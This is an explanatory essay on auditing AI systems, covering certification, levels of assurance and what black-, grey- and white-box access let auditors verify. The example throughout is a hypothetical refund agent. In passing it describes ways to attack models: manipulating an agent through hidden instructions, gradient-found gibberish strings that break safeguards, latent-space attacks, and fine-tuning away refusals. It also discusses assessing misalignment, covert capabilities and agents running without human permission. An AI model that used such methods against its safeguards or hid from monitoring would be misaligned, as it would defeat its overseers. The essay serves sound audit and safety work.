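# Audit methods for AI systems: what auditors can verify and what evidence certification should require

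## What is an AI audit, and what does a certificate assert?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against requirements set beforehand. The auditor reaches a reasoned conclusion about how far the evidence shows that the system or organisation meets them. Some audits end with a report, while others are part of a certification scheme, which is a set of rules specifying the requirements, the evidence needed, who may act as auditor, and when a certificate may be issued or withdrawn. A certificate states that a named system or organisation met named requirements at a given time.

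Most of the vocabulary of AI auditing comes from two older fields, financial auditing and the certification of products and factories. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define the certification terms in *Conformity assessment* (2020). The main financial auditing standard that applies to AI is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), in which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) tells accountants how to give assurance on things other than historical accounts.

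As of December 2026, demand for AI audits is well ahead of agreement on what an audit involves. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies to confirm that they are slowing down. Days later, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. A White House accord of 29 September calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objected that the accord doesn't say who qualifies or what independence requires. Her firm sells AI assurance and would gain from strict entry rules, but anyone can check the omission. An opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complained that Illinois now requires an audit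 from a profession that does not exist. Some also worry that bad audits are worse than none. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, fears a system of assessment that could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### A refund agent and its five requirements

A hypothetical online retailer puts an AI agent on its customer-service chat. An agent here is a program in which a language model writes replies and also takes actions through other software. The retailer bought access to the model from a supplier rather than training it. It then added written instructions, a tool for issuing refunds and a connection to its order database, which lets the agent read customers' names, addresses and purchase histories. The retailer is the agent's developer, but the model supplier is a separate firm, and the retailer's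 auditor may never get to inspect that firm.

A certification scheme might set five requirements for this agent:

1. **Few improper refunds.** Of the refunds the agent issues, no more than a set share, say 1 in 1,000, break the retailer's refund policy.
2. **Resistance to manipulation by users.** A customer who lies, or who hides instructions in a message, does not get the agent to act outside its permissions.
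3. **Protection of personal data.** The agent reveals a customer's data only to that customer.
4. **Handover to a human.** The agent passes the conversation to a member of staff when the customer asks, or when the case exceeds its authority.
5. **A working incident process.** When something goes wrong, staff notice, record it, fix it and tell the people affected.

The first four mainly concern how the agent behaves. The fifth concerns what the retailer's staff do when it misbehaves.

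### From requirement to conclusion

An audit runs along a chain: requirement, claim, evidence, finding, conclusion. A weak link early on spoils everything after it.

ISO/IEC define a requirement as a stated need or expectation, which can be general or detailed. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which adapts financial auditing to AI, calls for conditions definite enough for an auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. "Few improper refunds" doesn't meet that standard until someone defines "improper" and decides what to count. In an example from the IAASB, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases over the following three months, and the same customers would yield different results. Similarly, if a thief gets a single £5,000 refund from the refund agent, the share of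 refunds that are improper barely changes, but the share of money refunded improperly rises a good deal.

Suppose the retailer claims that 0.04% of the agent's refunds over six months broke policy. As evidence, it submits transaction logs, the notes of staff who rechecked a sample, and a description of how they chose the sample. The IAASB distinguishes the sufficiency of evidence, meaning its quantity, from its appropriateness, meaning its quality. A million log entries from a test copy of the agent would be plenty of evidence, but of poor quality. Under the *Framework for Assurance Audits*, the auditor first reads the documents and forms a preliminary opinion, then checks whether they are true, for example by watching staff rerun a calculation.

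Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 refunds at random and judges 9 of them improper. That is 0.3%, three times the limit and far above the retailer's own figure, so the finding on the first requirement is "not met". The conclusion combines the findings on all the requirements. The *Framework* requires every criterion to be met, so this one failure is enough to fail the agent.

If the decision is positive, the certifier issues a statement whose meaning is narrower than most readers would guess. According to ISO/IEC, the certifier decides whether fulfilment of the requirements "has or has not been demonstrated", so a retailer is denied a certificate if its agent failed or if its logs were too thin to judge. ISO and IEC add that the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. A certificate for the refund agent also does not mean that no improper refund will occur, because the first requirement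 allows some.

The source of the requirements matters as much as the quality of the evidence. An auditor can check the developer's own claims, or check the system against outside requirements, such as a law or a published standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most advanced AI companies, recommends doing both. For the handover requirement, the retailer might claim only that customers can reach a human "during business hours". An auditor could confirm that claim in full, but a customer locked out of an account on a Saturday night still couldn't reach anyone. Checking claims catches developers who make false ones, but it takes outside requirements to catch those who promise too little.

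Who does the measuring is a separate choice. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, often the organisation itself, measures the subject against the criteria, and the auditor examines the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. Either arrangement works with the retailer's own claims or with outside requirements. According to the *Framework*, direct measurement guards better against rubber-stamping, but checking the developer's work costs less when a competent internal team has already done the measuring.

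### Audits, evaluations and the people who do them

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or its maker. Someone who sends the refund agent 2,000 requests and counts the wrong payouts has evaluated it, even if no one set a limit in advance or relies on the number. An auditor may use the same count, but must compare it with a requirement and take responsibility for the conclusion. The *Framework* similarly distinguishes audits, which must produce an outcome, from risk assessments, which typically produce an open-ended list of risks.

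In practice, people use the word "audit" more loosely than this. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) applies it to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Under the *Framework*'s stricter usage, work by outsiders who lack adequate access to a system is valuable but isn't an audit. The stricter usage suits certification better, because a certifier with no right to see records could test the refund agent's replies at length and learn almost nothing about the incident process.

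ISO/IEC sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the thing assessed:

- In a **first-party** assessment, the organisation examines its own product or itself. The retailer's test team does this, and so does an outside consultant who works under the retailer's control.
- In a **second-party** assessment, someone with a user's interest does the examining. The retailer is in this position when it checks the supplier's language model before buying.
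- In a **third-party** assessment, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

Only a third party can certify. When the retailer itself announces that its agent meets a standard, the announcement is called a "declaration". Independence here means freedom from control, and the audited organisation may still pay the auditor. The *Framework* accepts such fees if there are strong safeguards against conflicts of interest, but reports that very little yet stops AI developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor.

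Accreditation bodies examine certifiers and formally recognise those that are competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain, the national accreditation body, UKAS, has accredited the certification firm BSI to certify organisations' arrangements for managing AI. That accreditation covers BSI's work as a certifier, not its clients or their products, so a vendor that advertises an "accredited" chatbot is misusing the word.

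### What a certificate can cover

A certificate can attach to an organisation's management system, to a particular AI system, or to a person's competence.

A management system is the set of policies, roles and regular reviews through which an organisation runs some part of its work. For AI, the main standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which BSI certifies against. The US accreditation body ANAB states in its *ISO/IEC 42001* that the system's design depends on the organisation's needs, size, structure and role, so two certified retailers may run quite different procedures. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard concerns organisational practices, and that even a sole trader who adopts it does not receive a certificate of personal competence.

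Certificates for particular systems are newer. In October 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported a joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Desai describes it as pairing SOC 2, an established examination by accountants of a service provider's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes technical testing of AI agents and a retest every quarter. Certificates for people are mostly training credentials, and the *Framework* notes that courses for AI auditors have begun to appear.

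Suppose the retailer holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An auditor has confirmed that someone is responsible for the agent, that managers review its risks on schedule, and that staff have a procedure for incidents. These checks don't measure how often the agent wrongly pays refunds. They are some evidence about it, because a company that reviews its refund figures is more likely to notice when they rise. But a well-run company can still operate an agent that any determined customer can persuade to pay a refund it shouldn't.

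Inferring good management from a system certificate is no safer. The agent might pass every behavioural test in March, and the retailer might give it a new tool for changing delivery addresses in April. The March result still holds for the March version, but whether anyone tests the new version depends on the retailer's management, which the system certificate may not have covered. Personal certificates are also limited, because a qualified engineer can leave or be overruled about the launch date.

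Brundage and colleagues call this mistake, judging the whole from one part, an abstraction error. They point out that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that an audit of a company's best-known system can miss a riskier one elsewhere. The retailer, for example, might have a second agent, for staff only, with a much higher refund limit. They also hold that an audit of a company building on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if the model itself has been audited. That seems too strict for the handover requirement, which an auditor can test on the finished agent. It is more persuasive for manipulation, because the purchased model may have a weakness that the retailer's auditor doesn't think to test.

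### How sure the auditor has to be

Two auditors can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of work. Accountants distinguish these cases by stating the level of assurance, which is how confident the auditor is entitled to be. The IAASB defines two levels by their "engagement risk", the risk that the auditor draws the wrong conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement.

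For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the agent met the refund requirement from January to June. For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the agent failed the requirement. A hurried reader can easily mistake this for a positive opinion. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just above a level that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance, so the IAASB requires the report to summarise the work the auditor did.

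Engagement risk has three components. Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises in the first place, control risk is the chance that the organisation's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Auditing textbooks multiply them. With invented figures for the refund agent, suppose there is a 20% chance that improper refunds exceed the limit, a 50% chance that the retailer's monitoring fails to catch this, and a 10% chance that the auditor's procedures also fail:

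0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.01

The auditor then has a 1% chance of wrongly clearing the agent. The auditor can directly influence only the last factor. Its complement, here 90%, is the detection probability, the chance that the audit finds a failure if one exists. The IAASB, however, treats these risks as matters of professional judgement and says that auditors cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance.

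Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively, internal controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Brundage and colleagues expand the two levels to four for frontier AI companies, and reserve the highest for audits that could rule out deliberate deception by the company. A scheme that never defines "improper refund" cannot fix that by asking for limited assurance instead, because the IAASB states that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

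## What can an auditor verify with each level of access?

The logical form of a claim determines what evidence could support it, and therefore what the auditor needs to see. One conversation with the refund agent can settle some claims about it, but even a million conversations would leave others unsettled.

### Five forms of claim

An auditor can most easily prove that a system *can* do something. If an auditor persuades the refund agent to refund a parcel that arrived intact, the transcript proves that a customer can manipulate it. Similarly, one working cyberattack written by a frontier developer's model is enough to prove that the model can write them. A failed attempt proves much less, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded.

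A claim that a system *never* does something is much harder to support. Suppose the auditor runs 3,000 conversations, drawn at random from the kinds customers really have, and the agent never reveals another customer's address. If it leaked an address in 1 conversation in 1,000, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no leaks in 3,000 conversations (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably lower. It may still be above zero, and the calculation covers only ordinary customers, not someone who spends an evening looking for wording that makes the agent leak an address. As Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a system will behave.

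Some claims are about what people did. The retailer might claim that its staff told every affected customer within three days of a data leak. To verify that, the auditor needs the incident tickets, the emails and their dates, because testing the agent can't show what the staff did. The same goes for a frontier developer's claim that its safety team approved a model before release.

A company may also claim that no other such system exists. The retailer, for example, says that none of its other agents can issue refunds. Even perfect records of the agent under audit can't establish this, so the auditor needs a complete list of something that every refund agent must use, such as accounts with permission to move money. For a frontier developer, the equivalent is computing power, because training a large model requires a great deal of it. The auditor tracks how the company used its computing power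 and checks this against what the company declared. If the declared projects account for only 70% of the chips' working hours, a hidden training run could be in the other 30%. Brundage and colleagues, who call this method compute accounting, consider it technically difficult and expect less thorough audits to take the developer's figures on trust.

Finally, a developer may claim that *the risk is low*. This judgement rests on claims of the other kinds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for low risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, through eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is a claim about what they can't do. Another is that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment, which depends partly on staff following procedures. A third, which nobody can demonstrate,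 is that the company's "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that it hasn't overlooked an important route to catastrophe. An auditor could confirm every record behind such a report and still reasonably disagree with its conclusion. The same applies, on a smaller scale, if the retailer claims that its agent poses little risk to customers.

### Black-box access

With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and examines outputs. An auditor who previously had only the developer's documents can now observe how the agent behaves, including behaviour the retailer didn't document. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access. It also describes advantages of black-box access alone: the same methods work regardless of the system's internals, the auditor can test situations that have not yet arisen, and the developer discloses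 less. The results are supposed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but they do so only if the auditor queries the version that customers use.

Black-box access can include much more than a customer's chat window. A developer can switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs, supply a "helpful-only" version of the model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, or reveal the chain of thought, which is the working that a model writes before its answer. These options help an auditor tell whether a model cannot do something or refuses to do it. If the refund agent resists 500 attempts at manipulation, the model itself may have resisted them, or a filter may have caught suspicious phrases. Repeating the attempts with the filter off shows the auditor which it was, and what would happen if a customer got past the filter.

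Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than black-box access, which was all that most outside audits of leading systems had at the time, for several reasons. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses miss unusual failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a system misbehave. Auditors with black-box access also can't examine a system's components separately. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself is little help, because models' explanations often don't match how they reached their decisions.

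### Grey-box and white-box access

Grey-box access exposes some of a system's internals. The most useful to an auditor are often the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the refund agent's decision comes down to one word, "approve" or "refuse", and in some difficult case it wrongly approves once in 10,000 tries. An auditor would need about 10,000 runs on average to see one failure by sampling alone, but could see the 0.01% probability in a single run by reading it directly. Real agents take many steps, so the reduction in runs is rarely this straightforward.

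An auditor who can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on chosen examples, can test for hidden abilities. Safety training often hides an ability without removing it, and Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous pathogen, for example, an auditor can train away its refusals and ask again.

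White-box access gives the auditor full access to the system, including its weights (the numbers set during training) and activations (the numbers the model computes as it handles an input). The auditor can then calculate gradients, which show how a small change to each number would affect the result. With an image system, the auditor can use gradients to guide the search for failures. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, but gradient methods still find strings of apparent gibberish that break a language model's safeguards and that human testers would be unlikely to try. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which researchers call a latent-space attack. A system that behaves well under such attacks will probably withstand ordinary inputs too, although the evidence Casper and colleagues cite for this comes from vision models.

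White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can compare the model's answers to self-declared conservatives and liberals, but those examples may not be typical. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's activations encode the user's politics. If they don't, the model can't tailor its answers to those politics. However, the auditor's detection tool may miss this information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such tools were imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models was an unsolved problem, so white-box access can strengthen the evidence that a failure is absent but can't prove it.

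How much an auditor loses without white-box access is debatable. Casper and colleagues concede that prompts written by people are among the best attacks on language models. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones, which a black-box auditor can also do. However, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) cites later experiments in which white-box attacks uncovered dangerous capabilities that input-output testing had missed entirely. Attacks developed on open models therefore provide some of the benefit of white-box access, but an auditor cannot know how much.

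### Staff, training data and records

Levels of access don't form a single scale with white-box access at the top. An auditor with complete access to a model's weights can't determine from them whether staff followed the incident process. Casper and colleagues call access to information about how a developer built and deployed a system "outside-the-box" access. This information includes the system's code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

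Access to training data lets an auditor find problems at their source. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful material and child-abuse content that others had overlooked. An auditor can also check whether test questions were in the training data, in which case a high score may only mean that the model memorized the answers. Internal test results show what the developer has already tested, so the auditor can test other things. Records are the main evidence for claims about procedure, and interviews show how people make decisions in practice. For example, the retailer's incident log might show no problems, but the auditor might learn from a supervisor that staff record complaints as "feedback" on busy weekends.

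Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information, and time as three separate dimensions. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they may leave extra access unused. More time also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model substantially before release.

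They combine the dimensions into three access levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. Minimal information can be as little as an assurance from the developer. In one case, OpenAI merely attested to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

Researchers use the labels inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access. Readers of an audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" therefore can't tell whether the auditor could fine-tune the model. The report would be clearer if it listed what the auditor could do.

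The retailer bought the refund agent's model and doesn't have the weights, so even an auditor with deep access to the retailer gets only black-box access to the model unless the supplier agrees to more.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Casper and colleagues asked what access lets auditors do. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues asked how much confidence an audit of a whole company could justify, given its access, time and methods. They defined four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

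| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several model versions, with chains of thought, output scores and removable filters; limited internal information | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; some attacks; document review; key interviews | Capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documentation; basic safeguard failures | Capabilities that need skilled testing; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
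| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, decision records and past incidents; some training data; staff from several departments | Rerunning a sample of internal tests; extensive attacks; checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
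| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing records; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring; study of model internals; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware suppliers |
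| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; weights and training data; full access for several independently chosen teams | Cryptographic and hardware proofs; surprise inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. At AAL-2, the auditor bases conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered directly, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, the auditor gives up most of that trust, and AAL-4 is meant for a company or country that would take every opportunity to cheat. Each level costs more than the one below. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most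 advanced companies.

They judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

The first large test came almost at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. The aim was to judge whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. This went beyond a typical AAL-1 audit in looking at each company's internal use as a whole. But the assessment window was only a month, and any participant could withdraw without the public learning of it. I'd place it between the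 two lower levels. — 

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment.

Two METR reviews from that autumn give some idea of what deeper access adds. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section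 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), the evaluators also had extensive private data. They again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed one of the company's own early-warning thresholds. The two reviews cover different risks, so they don't isolate the effect of access.

By the autumn, at least one developer was sharing information on roughly the scale that AAL-2 requires, a few months later than forecast. AAL-3 looks further off. It requires a multiyear engagement, authority to examine any area of concern, and payment from someone other than the audited company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges wrote this before the access began, and METR has since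 disagreed with Anthropic in public, but Anthropic can still revoke METR's authority. Dario Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

### Secrets and how to protect them

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. An outsider can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and a determined one might reconstruct parts of the model from its activations and gradients. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only version, and notes on how to defeat a safety filter would be valuable to criminals. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Staff also have to set up and supervise the access. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance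 than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

Most proposals for protecting a model during an audit let auditors use it without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In their view, the auditor loses only the ability to copy the model. Building an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open problem when they wrote. Auditors could also develop their tests on a complete mock-up of the model and data before the tests are run on the real model and data.

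Auditors can also inspect confidential material where the developer keeps it. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. In company mergers, "clean teams" examine confidential material but stay out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose similar arrangements for AI, along with secure test environments that prevent the auditor from removing the model and the developer from watching the tests. OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such an environment on specialised chips, but only with small systems that weren't in real use. Auditors have less privacy on the developer's own laptops than in such an environment.

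Auditors also have to protect confidential information. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames for unreleased models, and a rule that only the researchers evaluating a model may see what it writes. Its staff learn that even confirming they *don't* have access to something can reveal information. METR holds a SOC 2 Type I report, which covers the design of its controls at one date but not how well they worked over a period. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that US federally funded research centres act as assessors in the government's classified testing of models' cyber capabilities, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money.

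Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may be a greater danger than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them. This seems right about know-how, but it's less reassuring about theft of the weights, because every additional person with access is another target. On balance, the security objections justify controls on how auditors work but rarely justify keeping auditors out altogether.

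Secure access still leaves the public relying on the auditor's word. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

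### When the developer refuses

If the retailer refuses to give the auditor the refund agent's transaction logs, the auditor has to decide whether the retailer has shown that it meets the requirement, and whether the refusal suggests that it doesn't.

If no other evidence will do, the answer to the first is no, however good the reason for refusing.

When a company refuses an auditor's request without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse inference, meaning they should count the refusal against the company. They cite financial auditing as precedent, but practice there differs slightly. Under ISA 705, the IAASB's standard on modified opinions, an auditor who can't get enough evidence issues a qualified opinion if the possible errors are material but confined, and declines to give an opinion if they could be both material and pervasive. An adverse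 opinion, which states that the accounts are wrong, requires evidence of the errors.

How much a refusal reveals depends on who tends to refuse. Take the earlier assumption that there is a 20% chance that the agent exceeds the limit on improper refunds. Suppose also that retailers with a failing agent withhold their logs 60% of the time, and retailers with a sound one 15% of the time, perhaps over privacy. These figures are invented. After a refusal, the chance that the agent is failing becomes:

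(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.50

The refusal has raised the auditor's suspicion from 20% to 50%, which is a good reason to investigate but far from proof. If the auditor had instead asked for the model's weights, which the retailer doesn't have, the retailer would have said no whether its agent was sound or failing. The auditor would have learned nothing about the agent from that answer, and the suspicion would have stayed at 20%.

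An auditor should ask why the developer refused and offer a safer way to get the same evidence. Logs without customers' names would address a privacy objection, and a visit to the supplier's offices might address one about trade secrets. A developer that rejects every alternative looks worse than one that objected only to the first request. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers contest particular requests and having someone else decide, and Brundage and colleagues want independent mediation that is fast enough to keep disputes from stalling the audit.

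If the auditor never receives the evidence, it can still report a narrower conclusion, such as that three weeks of black-box testing found no successful manipulation. The report should also record what the auditor asked for and didn't get. METR's pilot with the four companies had no such safeguard against withdrawal. A company could leave silently, so the public wouldn't have known about the refusal or been able to infer anything from it.

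## What does a review of documents and records establish?

Suppose the retailer sends the auditor every policy, log and email about the refund agent. To judge whether the retailer meets the fifth requirement, a working incident process, the auditor has to rely on these records and the people who produced them.

### Design, implementation and operation

The auditor first checks whether the written procedure would meet the requirement if everyone followed it, because there is little point in checking how faithfully staff followed a procedure that wouldn't have worked. Suppose the procedure tells staff to write to affected customers "once the fault is fixed". If a fault takes six weeks to fix, customers hear nothing for six weeks, even though everyone did as instructed. The auditor can report that weakness without opening an incident file.

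If the design is sound, the auditor checks that the retailer put it in place, usually through a walkthrough, which follows one real incident from the first alert to the last email. The auditor might find that the alerts go to the inbox of someone who has left the company. One incident is often enough, because the auditor is only confirming that the procedure exists in practice.

An auditor needs many more records to establish whether the procedure operated throughout the period. The retailer might have reviewed every incident from January to April, lost the manager who ran the reviews, and held none in May or June. An auditor who walked through only a February incident would miss that lapse. This is why accountants offer a second type of SOC 2 report, Type II, which covers how controls worked over a period.

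In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) also distinguish between a control's design and its operation. They write about internal auditors, who report to a company's board rather than to the managers they examine, but an outside auditor needs much the same evidence. Their illustrative plan for a frontier developer allows 80 days for auditing incident response alone. In that time, the auditors read the procedures, incident logs and results of practice exercises, interview the response team, and examine the tools for containing a model or restoring an earlier version.

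### Asking, watching, reading and repeating

Suppose a supervisor at the retailer is meant to recheck 200 refunds every month. Asking her whether she does is easy and may bring up problems that nobody wrote down, but her answer depends on her memory and her wish to look diligent. The auditor can also watch her work through a batch. The auditor then doesn't have to rely on her memory, but sees only one afternoon, and people take more care when someone is watching.

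The supervisor's signed check sheets cover the full six months, but the signatures prove only that she signed. She may have done so without checking the refunds. To find out how well she checked them, the auditor rechecks the same 200 refunds. If the supervisor found 1 improper refund and the auditor finds 7, the control isn't working, even if the sheets are complete.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, ranks the four procedures from weakest to strongest as asking, observation, inspection and repeating the work. The order of the middle two depends on the control. If software blocks any refund above £200, an auditor who watches it block one learns a lot, because the software will do the same every time until someone changes it. Auditors combine procedures because even repeating the work may not show whether it was done the first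 time. In a month with no improper refunds, the supervisor could have written "none found" without checking anything, and the auditor's result would match hers.

Nobody can repeat a decision to launch a product, so the best evidence about it is usually what people wrote at the time, along with separate interviews with those who were present.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on an internal survey of staff about use of the model. METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and METR's earlier research had found that people give badly calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted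 one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

### Records from each stage of a system's life

Gomez and colleagues list records that an auditor would want for reasonable assurance about a frontier developer, with an example of how to use each. The main ones are:

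| Stage | Records | What the auditor does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Safety framework; unredacted board and risk-committee minutes; written limits on acceptable risk | Looks for a case where the framework stopped or changed a decision; checks whether any release went ahead despite unresolved concerns; compares release decisions with the limits |
| Training data | Records of where data came from and how it changed; privacy assessments; filtering logs | Traces a worrying output back to its source; checks that the developer answered requests to erase personal data on time; confirms that filters removed known kinds of harmful content |
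| Development | Saved copies of the weights; commit history (a dated log of changes to code and settings); bias tests | Checks that the tested version is the released one; looks for unauthorised or unexplained changes; checks that staff dealt with problems the tests flagged |
| Testing before release | Raw logs from red teams (testers who attack the system); results of dangerous-capability tests | Judges how serious the successful attacks were and whether the fixes address their causes; checks that testers tried hard enough to draw out abilities |
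| After release | Access and security logs; incident reports | Studies attacks that the safeguards blocked; checks that incidents led to changes in the model, the controls or the policy |

In most of these procedures, the auditor compares one record with another. Board minutes alone prove little more than that a meeting took place, but by comparing them with the release date, the auditor may find that the company launched a week after its head of safety objected. A developer might claim in its summary of red-team results that it fixed all twelve successful attacks, and the auditor might find from the raw logs that it only blocked the exact prompts used.

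The governance test in the first row is to look for a case where the framework changed a decision. This is a good way to tell whether a policy is working or exists only on paper, but it can be unfair to a company whose models never came near the limits, because it would have no such case to offer. The auditor then has to look for smaller signs, such as a manager who asked for more tests before signing.

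Only records and witnesses can establish where an AI system's data came from, who made the decisions about it, and what those people knew at the time. No amount of testing will supply these facts. If the retailer copied real conversations into the agent's instructions as examples, the auditor can't tell from the agent's replies whether those customers agreed. Or suppose an engineer reported in February that customers could get refunds by posing as couriers, and the retailer launched the agent in March anyway. A tester might discover this fault in the agent in June, but only the February report proves that the retailer knew about it. Ignoring that report was a separate fault in the retailer's incident process.

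All this depends on the records still existing. In a hypothetical example from Gomez and colleagues, auditors find that a company's incident logs contain too little of the conversations to explain what went wrong, because the company had deleted the key data on its normal schedule before anyone investigated. They suggest keeping flagged sessions for, say, 90 days. That may be long enough for an investigation, but an auditor reviewing January to June at the end of that period would have flagged sessions from only about the second half. Before the audited period begins, a scheme has to set how long developers must keep records.

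### How many records to read

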